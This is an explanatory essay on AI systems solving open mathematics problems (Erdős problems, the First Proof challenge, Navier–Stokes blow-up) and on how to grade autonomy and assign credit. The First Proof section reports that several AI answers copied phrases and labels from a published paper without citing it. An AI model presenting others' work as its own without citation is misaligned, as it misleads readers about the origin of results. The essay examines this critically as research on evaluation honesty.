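Describing all 63 technically correct answers as solutions to open problems would overstate the number of new results sixteenfold. The success rate also depends on what is counted. Of the 200 answers graded, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% solved the intended problem, while only 0.6% of all 700 attempts produced new results. None of these rates predicts how Aletheia would do on another list, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty. People also never graded the 488 answers that Aletheia had rejected or failed to complete,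 so they may have missed some correct ones.

Feng and colleagues expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but finding out whether anyone had already published a solution took longer. The skill they most needed was literature search, which OpenAI had badly misdescribed in October. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the total fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work.

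Even a thorough literature search cannot settle where an idea came from. The researchers read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the four solutions it seemed to rediscover. Aletheia could still have absorbed them in training, a risk the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism". People do something similar when they remember a chatbot's idea as their own, as participants in *The AI Memory Gap* did.

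The team thought that none of the four new solutions would justify a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

By then, Tao had started a public wiki to track AI-assisted work on the Erdős problems. In early February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight complete and two partial solutions that language models had produced autonomously and that still appeared new, including their own four. They called their classification an upper bound on novelty because someone might still find an earlier paper. The solution to Problem 397 had already stopped counting as new after people noticed the problem was almost identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for school students.

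### Grading autonomy

A person who hears that AI solved an open problem on its own may assume that the problem was important. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) proposes grading each result separately for the AI's share of the work and for mathematical significance. The paper compares this scheme to the standard levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles and applies it to its own results.

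| Significance | Mainly human | Human-AI collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable research | Two papers | Two papers, one of them generalising problem 1051 | A paper on eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

Problem 1051 shows why one grade would not be enough. Aletheia solved it autonomously, but the solution was minor. Mathematicians and AI systems then generalised it together into publishable research.

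The strongest evidence of Aletheia's ability in the table is the paper on eigenweights, constants that appear in certain formulas in arithmetic geometry. Human mathematicians had calculated some of these constants but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia found a general method without any intervention, using techniques from a field those mathematicians did not know well. They could hardly have hinted at an unfamiliar method, so a Clever Hans effect is very unlikely. People still posed the question, checked the answer and wrote the final paper, so "essentially autonomous" describes only how the problem was solved.

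The grades depend on an honest and complete account of what people did, so DeepMind's team also proposed "human-AI interaction cards", which list the prompts and responses behind a result. Readers can check a card only if the developer has kept and published the records.

### First Proof and the missing records

The First Proof challenge exposed that weakness. On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they gave everyone about a week to respond. The AI had to work without human help with any mathematical idea or with isolating the core of the problem. Withholding the answers did not fully rule out finding proofs in existing sources. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical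 to the ninth already existed, and that a sketch of the first was in an archived copy of its author's website.

OpenAI announced that six of its ten answers were probably correct, then withdrew one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran its model with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them, passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The model was still in training, so different versions solved different problems. OpenAI conceded that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

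The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes this prompting as rule-breaking. It is hard to say how much the prompting helped. Asking for a clearer explanation may add nothing mathematical, but pointing to the weakest step in a proof shows the model where to look, and finding that step takes an expert. OpenAI later published examples meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model. These give an idea of the help but cannot replace a transcript of the actual exchanges.

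Google DeepMind was stricter. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted in the questions unchanged and did not interact with the agent while it worked, even to ask about passages they did not understand. Most of the experts they consulted judged six answers correct, although two of the seven who assessed problem 8 thought the proof lacked necessary detail.

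The team did contribute in one way, by running two versions of Aletheia and using their own expertise to choose which answer to put forward for each problem. One version had four correct answers and the other five, so choosing between them added one or two to the score. This is a small instance of the advantage a prompter gains by recognising a valid plan among several guesses. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such selection can help a great deal and has little to do with the AI's ability.

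OpenAI's five and DeepMind's six therefore do not show which model was better. Together the two companies solved eight of the problems, at least partially, while the public solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests the companies may have had better unreleased models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, had asked "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" once humans are involved.

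For the second round, the organisers avoided the question by running the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university scaffolds that called publicly available models. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to answer them without further interaction. About 30 mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. The organisers describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

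At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. One proof took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees. The test was harder than a random sample of research questions because the organisers had tried candidate problems on several slightly weaker models and excluded any that those models could solve.

Three systems solved the second problem without human help during the test, but all of them adapted a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question. Several answers copied phrases, terminology and even labels from that paper without citing it. The author therefore deserved part of the credit for the solutions.

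### Who should get the credit

In June 2026 a working group convened by the mathematician Jim Portegies published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It states that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans" and that mathematicians should not give either to automated systems. Under the declaration, human authors remain responsible for errors and missing citations, and must disclose the tools they used. They should also try to find the earlier work behind an AI's output, and say in the paper if they cannot.

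The main argument for this position is accountability, which is also the reason journals give for refusing to list AI systems as authors. Aletheia's developers accept this argument and had people write the final papers, even for results they grade as essentially autonomous.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts credited to "OpenAI", with no human authors. About half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Human authors also make sign errors, but a named author would have had a stronger personal reason to check the work first.

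A rule about authorship doesn't record who did the work, so readers who treat an all-human author list as a list of contributors will underrate the AI. The Declaration's requirement to disclose tools reduces this risk if authors say what the tools did as well as which ones they used.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), writing about information theory in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose that authors describe the AI's role separately at each of four stages.

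| Stage | What authors would report |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Whether people posed it, AI refined it or AI originated it |
| Finding the solution | Whether the AI answered a direct prompt, exchanged ideas with researchers or worked in an automated loop |
| Verifying the solution | Whether the reasoning was unchecked or had passed a check by the authors, an independent expert or a proof assistant |
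| Explaining it | Whether the text came mainly from AI, from AI with human revision or from people |

On these scales, people formulated problem 728, short prompts and an automated prover produced the solution, a proof assistant verified it, and a person revised an explanation that AI had largely drafted. This short description is much more informative than the statement that AI solved the problem.

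Tian and Narayanan reject dividing credit by percentage because the shares depend on what one counts. For problem 728, counting proof steps would give nearly all the credit to GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, while counting hours would favour the forum participants and Sothanaphan. Contributions can also depend on one another, as when an AI proves a lemma about a problem that a person has first simplified.

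The two proposals disagree less than they seem to because they have different aims. The Leiden Declaration is about who should receive credit and answer for mistakes, whereas Tian and Narayanan say they want to describe the research process, not allocate intellectual credit. Their approach is more useful for judging capability because it identifies which tasks the AI performed and under what conditions. But these descriptions rely on authors' honesty as much as DeepMind's grades do. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators examine the whole workflow, including the model, tools, human interventions and review history, not just the finished proof.

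### Harder theorems and a dispute over a method

Weil's claim was false, but AI systems soon did far more than he had claimed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a leading journal. This result came within seven months of Bloom's correction and showed that AI could do more than look up answers. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Liu reports that in November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had long been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that he had found the proof with Claude and released it in Lean.

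Arguments about where the results came from became more important as the results did. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning they produce infinite speeds in a finite time, under a smooth outside force. A large group of AI agents produced the proof and about 230,000 lines of Lean code.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

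If Buckmaster is right, he and Alpöge deserve credit for the method, and OpenAI's proof is much weaker evidence that its agents can devise one. It is still strong evidence that they can turn a method into a complete, machine-checked proof, which is far beyond anything GPT-5 did in October 2025.

If OpenAI's agents did devise the method without help, as OpenAI says, Buckmaster and Alpöge might still have thought of it first, and mathematicians might still give them priority. Their priority would not reduce the ability the agents had shown. Similarly, Aletheia's four apparent rediscoveries earned it no credit for new theorems but suggested that it could have proved them.

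Who originated a method is therefore a separate question from what a system can do, although evidence about the first can bear on the second. Establishing who came first requires dates, drafts and messages, while assessing capability requires knowing what information reached the system before and during its work, including anything its developers had heard and passed on. The proof itself doesn't contain this evidence, even if Lean has checked it.

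On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any outside force, which is the harder and more important case. The proof makes it more credible that they had a powerful method of their own, but it cannot establish whether OpenAI used that method. It also raises the same question of credit, since readers will want to know which ideas came from the two mathematicians and which from the AI.
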